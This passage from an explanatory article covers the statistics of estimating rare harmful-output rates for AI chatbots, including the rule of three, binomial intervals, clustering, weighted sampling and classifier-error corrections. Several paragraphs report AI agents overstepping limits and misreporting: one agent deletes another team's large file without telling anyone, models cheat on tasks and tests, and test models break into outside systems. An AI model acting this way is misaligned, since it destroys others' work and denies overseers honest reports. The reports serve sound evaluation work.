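Companies leave some traffic out deliberately, often for good reason. Many chatbots let users opt out of having their conversations used to improve the product, and a company may also exclude those conversations from its safety studies. Temporary and deleted chats may be gone before anyone draws a sample. Business contracts often restrict what a deployer can do with a customer's data. Some require zero data retention, which means the deployer doesn't store prompts and answers after processing them.

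An automated filter can still check zero-retention traffic as it passes through. But nobody can later re-label the answers with a better classifier, as Anthropic did with its contractors' transcripts, or connect requests that look harmless individually. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks on customers only by looking across many requests over time. Partly for that reason, it is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days.

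These exclusions are unlikely to be random. Heavily regulated businesses have the most reason to ask for zero retention, and their employees probably use a model differently from teenagers at home. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive. An Anthropic study found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, but it covered only consumer use and excluded users with malicious aims. Its rate therefore doesn't describe Claude's business traffic or its most hostile users.

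A precise count may not come with a description of what it covers. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems, or about one per 47,000 runs. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the company had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, or whether there had been any other incidents. Without those answers, nobody outside Anthropic can tell which kinds of test that rate describes.

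### Test failure rates are not rates in use

The opposite mistake is to treat a failure rate from a test as the rate in everyday use. This mistake is easy to make with OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, the source of the 13 categories in the table, because of the name. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet answer well. In 2026, it repeated its warning about average traffic for GPT-5.6.

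OpenAI had a sensible reason for choosing hard cases. Its recent models already scored close to perfect on an older standard test, and OpenAI said when it released GPT-5 that this test was no longer useful for detecting small improvements.

Selecting hard cases for a test can make a model's failure rate much higher than it is in use. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers in a million conversations, a rate of 0.01%. Testers collect those 100 conversations, add 100 similar ones that went well, and run the model on all 200. If it answers much as it did before, it will fail about 50% of the test. If the testers had added 900 easy conversations instead of the 100 similar ones, the test rate would have been about 10%.

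These tests also differ from real use because OpenAI runs them on the model without system-level safeguards, so users might never see some of the answers that fail.

Building a test from past failures can also make a new model look better than it is, because the test will include many mistakes that the old model tends to make and few that only the new one makes. This may explain some of the drop from 72.7% to 7.4% on mental health, although a drop that large probably also reflects a real improvement.

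Hard tests and production rates suit different kinds of harm. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on that model's safety report, thezvi cares little whether someone can trick a model into hateful statements, as long as such outputs are rare in practice. For that kind of harm, a production rate is more informative than a hard test. It is much less informative for help with a biological weapon, where a single success could be catastrophic.

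Independent tests need the same caution. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

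Each of these figures is an average over 25 scenarios, so each scenario counts for 4% of the result, but real work doesn't come in those proportions. An agent that cheats half the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 2%. It would cheat on 15% of its tasks at a company where situations like that one make up 30% of the work, and on 0.005% where they make up 0.01%.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, because all of them face the same scenarios. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but smaller gaps are less certain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not be better than Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0%. The models might also rank differently for a company whose work resembles only a few of the scenarios.

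Rates can differ just as much between tests of the same behaviour. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of the passes involved cheating when the prompt did not forbid it. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs from one cybersecurity benchmark and in 3.4% of successful runs in another study. Some of that gap comes from the denominators, since the 0.3% figure includes failed attempts in its total and the other two do not. The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the models' overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% on the same tasks.

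## How many outputs must be checked before a tiny rate means anything?

Even if a deployer defines harm carefully and samples from all of its traffic, chance can make its published rate wrong. Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful and reviewers label every response correctly. If they check 5,000 random responses, they have a 61% chance of finding no harmful ones, which gives a rate of zero. They have a 30% chance of finding exactly one, which gives 0.02%, twice the true rate. No sample of that size can give the true rate of 0.01%, because 0.01% of 5,000 is half a response.

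These chances come from the binomial model, which describes the number of failures in a series of independent checks. If each check has a probability p of turning up a harmful response, the probability of finding exactly k of them in n checks is:

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n checks are the failures. The model applies only if the checks are independent, but some requests can be riskier than others. A response drawn at random from mixed traffic is harmful with probability p, the overall rate, even if nearly all the danger comes from a few kinds of request.

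### What a clean sample can rule out

If reviewers find no failures at all, the formula shrinks to (1 − p)^n. A high true rate would make a clean sample very unlikely, so a clean sample is evidence against high rates. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would have produced a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and:

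upper bound ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 10,000 checks find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, a service that gives 50 million responses a week could be giving 15,000 harmful ones, and a sample of 10,000 would still have a 5% chance of containing none. For 99% confidence, the upper bound rises to 4.6 in 10,000.

Doctors have used the rule of three for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it when surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "zero events" to ask how many patients the investigators studied and how thoroughly they looked, but the rule addresses only the first question.

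The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for side effects in patients of different ages. If 500 of the 10,000 clean responses went to teenagers, the upper bound for teenagers is 3 in 500, or 0.6%. That is 20 times the bound for all users, although reviewers found no harmful responses in either case.

If a check of 100 outputs finds none harmful, the upper bound on the harmful-output rate is 3%, however safe the system is. The bound is not an estimate of the rate, and a high bound may only mean that few outputs were checked.

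The same arithmetic shows in advance how many checks a claim needs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of test prompts has less than a 5% chance of a clean result, with no harmful answers, on 299 independent prompts. AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, is big enough for that test. Telling a low rate from an even lower one takes more prompts. The paper calculates that 458 clean prompts are needed to shift the odds tenfold from a rate of 1% towards a rate of 0.5%. The number of prompts needed rises in inverse proportion to the rate, so ruling out a rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean prompts, far more than a typical benchmark has.

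To support its figure of "under one in 7 million", Google would need to check about 21 million outputs (3 × 7 million) and find no violations. At one minute each, that would take one person 350,000 hours, or about 175 years of full-time work, so nobody is likely to establish such a rate by hand. If Google had checked only 7 million outputs and found no violations, the upper bound on the rate would be about one in 2.3 million.

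Each failure that the reviewers do find raises the number of checks needed:

| Failures found | Checks needed to support "under 1 in 10,000" | Checks needed to support "under 1 in 7 million" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 21 million |
| 1 | 47,000 | 33 million |
| 2 | 63,000 | 44 million |
| 3 | 78,000 | 54 million |

A deployer that checks only the minimum number of responses will often fail its own test. Suppose its true rate is one in 20,000, half of what it wants to claim. It checks 30,000 responses, hoping to find no failures and announce a rate under one in 10,000. It has only a 22% chance of finding none. Even with a true rate of one in 100,000, the chance would be 74%. The deployer shouldn't keep drawing new samples until one has no failures, because even a system with a true rate of exactly one in 10,000 has about a one in 20 chance of passing with each sample.

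### Intervals for a handful of failures

Now suppose reviewers find three harmful responses in 100,000. The obvious estimate of the true rate is 3 per 100,000, but one way of calculating a 95% interval gives a range from about 0.6 to 8.8 per 100,000, with the top 14 times the bottom. This method allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. If the true rate were 0.6 per 100,000, reviewers would have only a 2.5% chance of finding three or more harmful responses, and if it were 8.8, the same chance of finding three or fewer.

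This is the Clopper–Pearson interval. It shows how much a figure like Snap's 0.01%, published without a sample size, can vary in meaning:

| Harmful responses found | Responses checked | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.005% to 0.018% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.008% to 0.012% |

A deployer that finds one failure in 10,000 outputs can't rule out a true rate five times as high as the one it publishes. If it finds 100 failures in a million outputs, the published rate is the same, but the deployer can rule out a true rate more than about a fifth higher.

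The precision of a low rate depends mostly on how many failures the reviewers find. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, recommend setting the margin of error as a share of the rate, between 10% and 50%, because a fixed margin can be useless for rare events. In their example, the margin is 0.04 percentage points and the true rate is one in a million. The interval then runs from zero to about 401 in a million, which will nearly always contain the true rate but is much too wide to be useful.

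For a margin of plus or minus 40% of the rate, their simplest formula gives:

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (0.4² × p)

Measuring a small rate p to within 40% takes about 24/p checks, enough to expect 24 failures. That is 240,000 checks for a rate of one in 10,000 and 24 million for one in a million. Using the more cautious Clopper–Pearson method, McGrath and Burke get 34 million for one in a million. By that method, a rate of one in 7 million would take roughly 240 million checks, over ten times as many as it takes to support an upper bound of one in 7 million when no failures are found.

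### Why the usual margin of error breaks down

Most introductory courses teach a simpler interval, the Wald interval. It takes the observed rate p̂ and adds and subtracts a margin based on the bell-shaped normal distribution:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For three failures in 100,000, this formula gives an interval of −0.4 to 6.4 per 100,000. The lower limit is impossible and the upper limit is too low, because the formula uses the symmetrical normal distribution to approximate the binomial distribution, which is lopsided near zero. If the reviewers find no failures, p̂ and the margin are both zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero and implies perfect safety, even if they checked only ten responses.

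Suppose the true rate is one in 100,000 and many teams each check 10,000 responses. About 90% of the teams will find no harmful responses, and their 95% Wald intervals will all miss the true rate. The intervals will therefore contain the true rate for only about 10% of the teams, rather than the intended 95%.

Larger samples help, but not steadily. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. At 591 checks it does so 94.5% of the time, close to the intended 95%, but at 592 checks it does so only 79.2% of the time. This happens because the interval for a sample with exactly one failure ends just above 0.5% at 591 checks and just below it at 592. About 15% of samples have exactly one failure, and at 592 checks their intervals all miss the true rate.

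Textbooks often say that the Wald interval is safe if np is at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues object that nobody can check this without already knowing p, and that meeting the condition doesn't guarantee good results. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) also found the Wald interval among the least accurate methods in simulations of text classification. The problem there arose at rates near 100%.

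Better methods exist. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial probabilities. The Wilson interval still relies on the normal distribution, but it tests each possible true rate in turn and computes the margin from that rate instead of the observed one, so the margin doesn't vanish when the observed rate is zero. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, an assumption about which rates are plausible before anyone has seen the data, then updates it with the results and takes the middle 95% of what remains. (With zero failures, its lower end is set to zero.)

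| Method | No failures in 10,000 (per 100,000) | 3 failures in 100,000 (per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 to 0 | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 37 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| Wilson | 0 to 38 | 1.0 to 8.8 |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 25 | 0.8 to 8.0 |

For the clean sample, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 30 per 100,000, while the Clopper–Pearson interval gives 37. They differ because the rule of three applies the whole 5% chance of error to the upper limit. Clopper–Pearson applies 2.5% to each limit, even though a lower limit of zero can't be too high. Either convention is acceptable if the deployer names it.

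Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval, which is simpler and gives very similar results. They consider Clopper–Pearson intervals unnecessarily wide for general use. That objection is sensible when errors in either direction are equally bad, but a company that claims a low rate should worry more about an upper bound that is too low. A system with a true rate just above 25 per 100,000 has about an 8% chance of producing no failures in 10,000 checks, and the Jeffreys interval would then exclude the true rate. With Clopper–Pearson, the chance that the upper bound is too low is never more than 2.5%, so it seems the better choice for a safety claim.

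The Jeffreys result also depends on its prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting answers when no events are observed. After 10,000 checks with no harmful outputs, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.030%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.019%. The paper recommends basing the prior on real information, such as the measured rate of an earlier version of the same model. This makes good use of the evidence, but a deployer could choose a prior that makes the rate look low, so readers would need to see the prior and the result without it.

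### Proving that a rate is above zero

A sample with no harmful outputs leaves the lower end of the interval at zero, even for a system that will certainly produce one eventually. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to raise that lower end without waiting to find a harmful output by chance.

The method works on one prompt at a time. A language model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The possible answers form a branching tree, and the probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities along it. If a partial answer is already harmful, the method counts everything that could follow it as harmful too. It searches part of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. Unsearched branches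 can only add to the total, so the sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer, as judged by the chosen test for harm, whereas a 95% confidence interval can miss the true rate.

The tree is far too big to search in full, so the researchers look first where harm is likely. They compare the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt, then favour branches where the activity looks more like that of the harmful answers. If this guidance is poor, the bound will be low and not very informative, but still valid.

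In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of a bomb. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate ran from zero to about 5%. With the same budget and settings, the new method proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 6 in 10 million. Random sampling would need about 5 million answers for a 95% chance of producing one harmful answer at that rate. This lower bound depended heavily on temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. At the lowest temperature tested, the bound was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which proves that the rate isn't zero but has no practical importance.

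A bound like this can refute a claim that a model never gives a certain harmful answer, but it can't support a claim that harmful answers are rare. That takes an upper bound, which still comes from ordinary sampling. The method also applies to a single prompt, while a harmful-output rate averages over all the prompts that users send. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend it to collections of prompts. So far they have tested it on three small open models, mostly using word lists to identify harmful outputs, and they acknowledge that their guidance may work less well on larger models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling of a model's outputs, which can estimate the probability itself but doesn't guarantee a bound.

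### Messages from the same conversation

All the sample sizes so far assume independent checks. Reviewers who read whole conversations learn less from each message, because harmful responses tend to cluster in the same conversations.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. For harmful responses, it has a simple meaning when the overall rate is tiny: if one response in a conversation is harmful, ρ is roughly the chance that any other response in it is harmful too. With m messages from each conversation, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

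design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of messages divided by the design effect. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 messages in conversations of 20 messages each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 100,000 messages give about as much information as 21,000 independent ones. If none is harmful, the upper bound is about 0.014% instead of 0.003%. If three are harmful, the Wilson interval widens from 1.0–8.8 per 100,000 to 0.4–24 per 100,000.

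The effective sample size would be the full 100,000 if the correlation were zero and 5,000, the number of conversations, if it were one. Anglin recommends using the effective sample size in the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula, with a further correction when the texts come from only a few people. In one set of simulations, with 20 people and about 30 texts each, Agresti–Coull intervals contained the true value 93.0% of the time without that correction and 94.7% with it.

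A deployer with no failures has an awkward problem, because it can't estimate ρ. Nobody can tell whether failures cluster without seeing some. Dental researchers ran into this when they checked whether a fluoride varnish harmed young children. Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017), in *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, report 10,249 treatments of 2,424 children and no adverse events related to the varnish. A child who reacts badly once may well react again, so the treatments weren't independent. The researchers calculated the upper bound for three possible correlations:

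| Correlation between treatments of the same child | Upper bound on adverse events |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035% |
| 0.5 | 0.092% |
| 1 | 0.148% |

The first bound matches 3 divided by 8,548, the number of times staff reached a parent afterwards. Dividing by all 10,249 treatments would have given 0.029%, but would have counted every child staff couldn't follow up as unharmed. A deployer that finds no harmful outputs in its sample could publish the same kind of table, which would be more honest than publishing a single bound without saying that it assumes independence.

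The simplest remedy is to check one random message from each conversation. Drawing single messages at random from a very large pool has almost the same effect. If a deployer checks 200,000 of 50 million responses, or 0.4%, it will rarely pick two from the same 20-message conversation, and the design effect is close to one. Reviewers often need to read the rest of the conversation to judge a response, but they can still count only the message that was drawn.

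### Checking risky outputs more often

Reviewers who sample responses at random spend most of their time on harmless ones. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, they read an average of 10,000 responses for each failure they find. A deployer can find more failures with the same effort by checking risky-looking responses more often, and can then correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall rate.

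As with Anthropic's uneven monitoring, the deployer can correct the estimate by dividing each count by the known chance of selection. This gives an unbiased estimate for all traffic if every response had some chance of selection and the deployer recorded that chance. Reviewers who read whatever looks suspicious can't make this correction because they don't know how likely they were to pick each response.

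Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has used this approach every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. Each item first gets a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models, and the system turns the score into a sampling weight:

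weight = views × (score^γ + ε)

The exponent γ (gamma) controls how strongly the sample favours risky items. If γ is zero, the score has no influence, and in normal use Pinterest sets it to one. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero. An item's chance of selection on each draw, p, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A language model then labels each sampled item as 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and the estimate is:

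prevalence = sum of (views × label / p) ÷ sum of (views / p)

The risk score affects only which items the system picks, not how they are labeled, so a mistaken score can make the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much worse in a simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the right value on average, but its intervals became 63% wider.

With the same number of labels, sampling Pinterest's real traffic with the risk score found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations in three policy areas as sampling by views alone. The company keeps the actual prevalence confidential, so outsiders can't tell how precise the published estimates are in absolute terms.

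The simulation used 300,000 invented items, of which about 0.5% broke the policy, and 10,000 labels. Raising γ from zero to one increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the intervals about 46% narrower. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a deployer would need about 3.4 times as many labels to get the same improvement by checking more items.

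Favoring risky items too strongly widens the intervals. Raising γ from one to two made them about 15% narrower. With γ at four, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the intervals were 2.9 times as wide as with γ at one and about one and a half times as wide as with no risk score.

This happens because the items that look safe become too rare in the sample. Take two items with the same number of views, one with a score of 1 and the other with 0.1. The first is ten times as likely to be picked when γ is 1, and 10,000 times as likely when γ is 4. If the second item is picked when γ is 4, it has to count 10,000 times as much as the first. The estimate then depends heavily on whether a few such items happen to be in the sample. The effective sample size fell to about 1% of the number of labels. Dobi and colleagues recommend using the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

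A chatbot deployer can use a simpler version with two groups. Suppose a risk score picks out the riskiest 1% of responses. Reviewers check 1,000 of those and find 50 harmful ones, then check 9,000 from the other 99% and find none. Dividing 50 by 10,000 gives 0.5%, which is ten times too high because the sample contains so many risky responses. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives the right estimate:

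(1% × 5%) + (99% × 0%) = 0.05%

The zero in the second group is only an estimate. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 9,000 ordinary responses, or 0.033%, could be harmful. Ordinary responses make up nearly all the traffic, so they could add about 0.033 percentage points to the overall rate, bringing it to 0.083%. The risky group's 5% rate has a 95% interval from 3.7% to 6.5%, so that group contributes between 0.037 and 0.065 percentage points. If both groups were at the top of their ranges, the overall rate would be about 0.098%, although that combination is unlikely.

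A simple random sample of 10,000 responses from the same traffic would typically contain five harmful ones, giving an interval from 0.016% to 0.12%. The two-group sample is therefore much stronger evidence against a rate below 0.05% than against a rate above it. Checking more of the risky responses wouldn't change that, because most of the remaining uncertainty about how high the rate could be comes from the ordinary responses. Reviewers would need to check about 60,000 ordinary responses and find none harmful to cut that group's possible contribution from 0.033 to 0.005 percentage points.

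The result also depends on what the risk score misses. Each ordinary response in the sample stands for 11 times as much traffic as each risky one, so a single harmful response among the 9,000 ordinary ones would raise the estimate from 0.05% to 0.061%. If the score responds to alarming words, harmful responses without them will fall into the ordinary group, where reviewers check only a small fraction of the traffic.

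## How much does an imperfect classifier distort a tiny rate?

The confidence intervals in the previous section assume that every label is correct. When the true rate is tiny, wrong labels can distort the measured rate far more than chance does, and checking more outputs doesn't fix them.

If 100 of a million responses are harmful, the true rate is 0.01%. A classifier with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 80 of the harmful responses and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. With about 1,080 flags in total, the measured rate would be 0.108%, almost 11 times the true rate, and about 93% of the flags would be false.

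If a classifier flags 1,080 of a million responses, the 95% confidence interval for the flagged rate is 0.102% to 0.115%, far above the true harmful-output rate of 0.01%. With 100 million responses, the interval would be ten times narrower but still centred on about 0.108%.

The same reasoning works for any classifier. It flags a share of the harmful responses equal to its recall, and a share of the harmless ones equal to its false positive rate:

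measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

If people read all 1,080 flags and throw out the false ones, the second term disappears and the rate falls to 80 in a million, or 0.008%. That is slightly too low because the classifier missed 20 harmful responses. If it had caught only one in five harmful responses, the company would have published 0.002%, a fifth of the true rate.

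### Which error matters more

When a rate is calculated from raw flags, false positives usually distort it most. Dobi and colleagues give an example from their work on Pinterest's daily estimates in which 0.1% of views go to violating content. A labeller with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would then produce a figure about 90% too high. Missed violations lower the figure by a tenth of the true rate, while false positives add almost as much as the true rate itself. At a true rate of 0.01%, the same labeller's figure would be nearly 11 times the true rate.

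Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts for the fewest false positives, as long as recall stays acceptable. According to Dobi and colleagues, the false positives are rarely innocent content, and experts usually find that they come close to violating the policy. A chatbot deployer's false positives may be more innocent, since a classifier that reacts to the subject of suicide could flag a reply that handled it perfectly.

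An accuracy score doesn't show how much a classifier distorts a tiny rate. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. Pinterest's labeller came within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy on test sets that experts had checked, which is a good result but doesn't establish whether the false positive rate is 0.1% or 0.01%. In the Pinterest example, lowering that rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would cut the error from 90% to almost nothing, because the number of false positives would happen to almost equal the number of missed violations.

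The balance between the two errors depends partly on where the deployer sets the classifier's threshold, the score above which it flags a response. The error rates below are invented, but all three rows describe the same million responses, with 100 harmful ones:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 0.51% |
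| Medium | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 0.108% |
| Strict | 40% | 0.001% | 40 | 10 | 0.005% |

The measured rate varies a hundredfold even though the chatbot's answers are identical. The strict setting has the highest precision, 80%, but it gives a rate half the true one.

OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its October 2025 figures on sensitive conversations that to detect a useful share of the unsafe ones, "we have to tolerate some false positives." It compared the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose a test detects 99% of sick people and clears 99% of healthy ones. Among a million people, it will flag 99 who are sick and about 10,000 who aren't, so a person with a positive result has about a 1% chance of having the disease.

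OpenAI estimated that one in 10,000 ChatGPT messages (0.01%) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It didn't publish the precision or recall behind that estimate, so outsiders can't tell whether it is too high or too low. OpenAI did warn that even small differences in how it measures these messages can significantly change the numbers.

A raw rate includes false flags, so the classifier's false positive rate can't be much higher than the raw rate. If Snap's 0.01% was simply the share of My AI responses that software flagged, the software wrongly flagged at most about one harmless response in 10,000. If Google got its figure of under one in 7 million the same way, its classifier would have had to make fewer than one false flag per 7 million harmless Overviews. It seems more likely that people reviewed the flags.

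A tiny published rate probably comes from a strict classifier, human review of the flags, or both. Both methods reduce false positives, but a strict classifier also misses more harmful outputs. So although false positives dominate raw counts, a reader who sees a published rate of 0.01% should worry more about missed cases.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a deployer knows its classifier's error rates, it can work backwards from the measured rate to the true one. Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides of the earlier formula leaves the true rate multiplied by the gap between recall and the false positive rate. Dividing by that gap gives:

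true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the first example, it subtracts the 0.1% false positive rate from the measured 0.108%, which leaves about 0.008%, and divides by 0.799 to recover the true rate of 0.01%. When only flags that people have confirmed are counted, the false positive rate is zero and the correction is just division by recall. For example, if a classifier finds one case in five and the confirmed rate is 0.002%, the corrected rate is 0.01%.

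The deployer has to know the false positive rate very precisely to correct for it. If the deployer in the first example thought its false positive rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate would be about 0.022%, more than twice the true rate. If it thought the false positive rate was 0.11%, the corrected rate would be −0.0025%, which is impossible.

The human-labelled validation sets that deployers use to measure a classifier's errors are rarely big enough to measure a very low false positive rate precisely. Suppose people label 3,000 responses as harmless and the classifier flags none of them. By the rule of three, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If the measured harmful-output rate is 0.108%, the true rate could then be anywhere from 0.01%, if nearly all the flags are false, to 0.135%, if none are.

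To get the corrected rate to within 25% of the true rate, the deployer would need to know the false positive rate to within about 0.002 percentage points, which takes nearly 10 million human labels. A deployer who could get that many labels wouldn't need the correction, because having people count the harmful cases in a random sample of about 615,000 responses gives the same precision.

Even a deployer that knew both error rates exactly could get a negative corrected rate by chance. In a sample of 10,000 responses from the same traffic, the classifier would wrongly flag about 10 on average. The corrected rate is negative whenever the classifier flags fewer than 10 responses in total, which happens in about 36% of such samples. It is sensible to round a negative result up to zero, but a "0%" published on that basis would be a product of random variation in the sample.

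Uncertainty about recall distorts the rate less. Anglin gives the example of a classifier that finds 88% of 30 known cases. The Wilson interval for its recall runs from 72% to 96%, so correcting a confirmed rate of 0.01% would give a rate between about 0.0105% and 0.014%. But at one harmful response in 10,000, a deployer would have to read about 300,000 random responses to collect 30 cases.

Deployers can find harmful examples faster in user complaints or deliberate attacks, but these may be easier to recognise than the ones nobody reported. If so, the classifier's recall will look better than it is. Readers often can't tell how uncertain a recall estimate is, either. In an informal search of peer-reviewed articles that reported the performance of language-model classifiers, Anglin found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

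A classifier's false positive rate also depends on the traffic mix. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses about suicide and self-harm and 0.001% of all other harmless responses. If the first group makes up 1% of traffic, the overall false positive rate is about 0.05%. On a validation set with equal numbers from the two groups, it would be about 2.5%. A deployer that put 2.5% into the formula would get a negative harmful-output rate for almost any real traffic.

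For this reason, Dobi and colleagues estimate the labeller's errors on items drawn the same way as the main sample. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards. It applies the correction only when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human ones gets large enough to look like a real trend. For a measured rate of 0.01%, a false positive rate of 0.001% would meet the first condition, so the correction is most needed at very low rates, where it is also least reliable.

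### Adding human labels

Some newer methods combine a large set of outputs labelled only by a language model with a small random set labelled by both the model and people, without estimating recall and the false positive rate separately. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them.

The simplest correction is prediction-powered inference (PPI). Suppose people label 100,000 responses and find 10 harmful ones, while the classifier flags 108 of the same responses. The classifier's rate on this sample is too high by 98 in 100,000, or 0.098 percentage points. If the classifier flags 0.108% of all traffic, PPI subtracts those 0.098 points and estimates a harmful rate of 0.01%.

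A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the classifier counts:

estimated rate = human rate + λ × (classifier's rate on the large set − classifier's rate on the small set)

Both classifier rates come from the same classifier, so its errors cancel out on average. Setting λ (lambda) to one gives ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI), while setting it to zero uses only the human labels. The best value depends on how closely the classifier's labels agree with the human labels.

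Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the classifier is perfect. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be. Rogan–Gladen does worse partly because it uses the human-labelled set only to estimate the classifier's errors. It ignores how many harmful cases people found there, which is direct evidence about the true rate.

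They also tested the methods on 414 to 494 human comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, using language models to predict which answer people had preferred. They used people's labels for a random tenth of the comparisons to correct for errors in the predictions. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out almost nothing. The uncorrected intervals were narrow but unreliable, and for some pairings they never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits.

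These are rates near the middle of the scale, and the paper's simulations covered only true rates from 10% to 90%. But its formulas also apply to rare events if the human-labelled set is big enough to contain a fair number of them. For the classifier in the first example, and assuming an unlimited supply of classifier labels, they give the following requirements for an estimate within 25% of the true rate:

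| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 615,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 9.8 million |
| PPI | 6.3 million |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 580,000 |

Ordinary PPI needs ten times as many human labels as a method that ignores the classifier, because the classifier's false positives add far more noise than its correct flags remove. PPI++ avoids this by setting λ to about 0.07, which gives the classifier almost no weight, so it needs only 6% fewer human labels than a method that ignores the classifier.

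For rare events, that saving is roughly recall multiplied by precision, which here is 80% × 7.4%, or about 6%. The strict classifier in the threshold table would do better, at 40% × 80%, or 32%. Even with that saving, the deployer would need more than 400,000 human labels. Weighted sampling can save more, because it directs human labeling to the responses most likely to be harmful.

The older Rogan–Gladen correction has one advantage over PPI and PPI++, which need a random sample of the traffic. It can use a set with extra harmful examples, provided the classifier makes mistakes on them at the same rate as in real traffic. That makes it practical for a deployer whose staff have already confirmed every flag and who only needs to estimate recall.

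### A gate that flagged nothing

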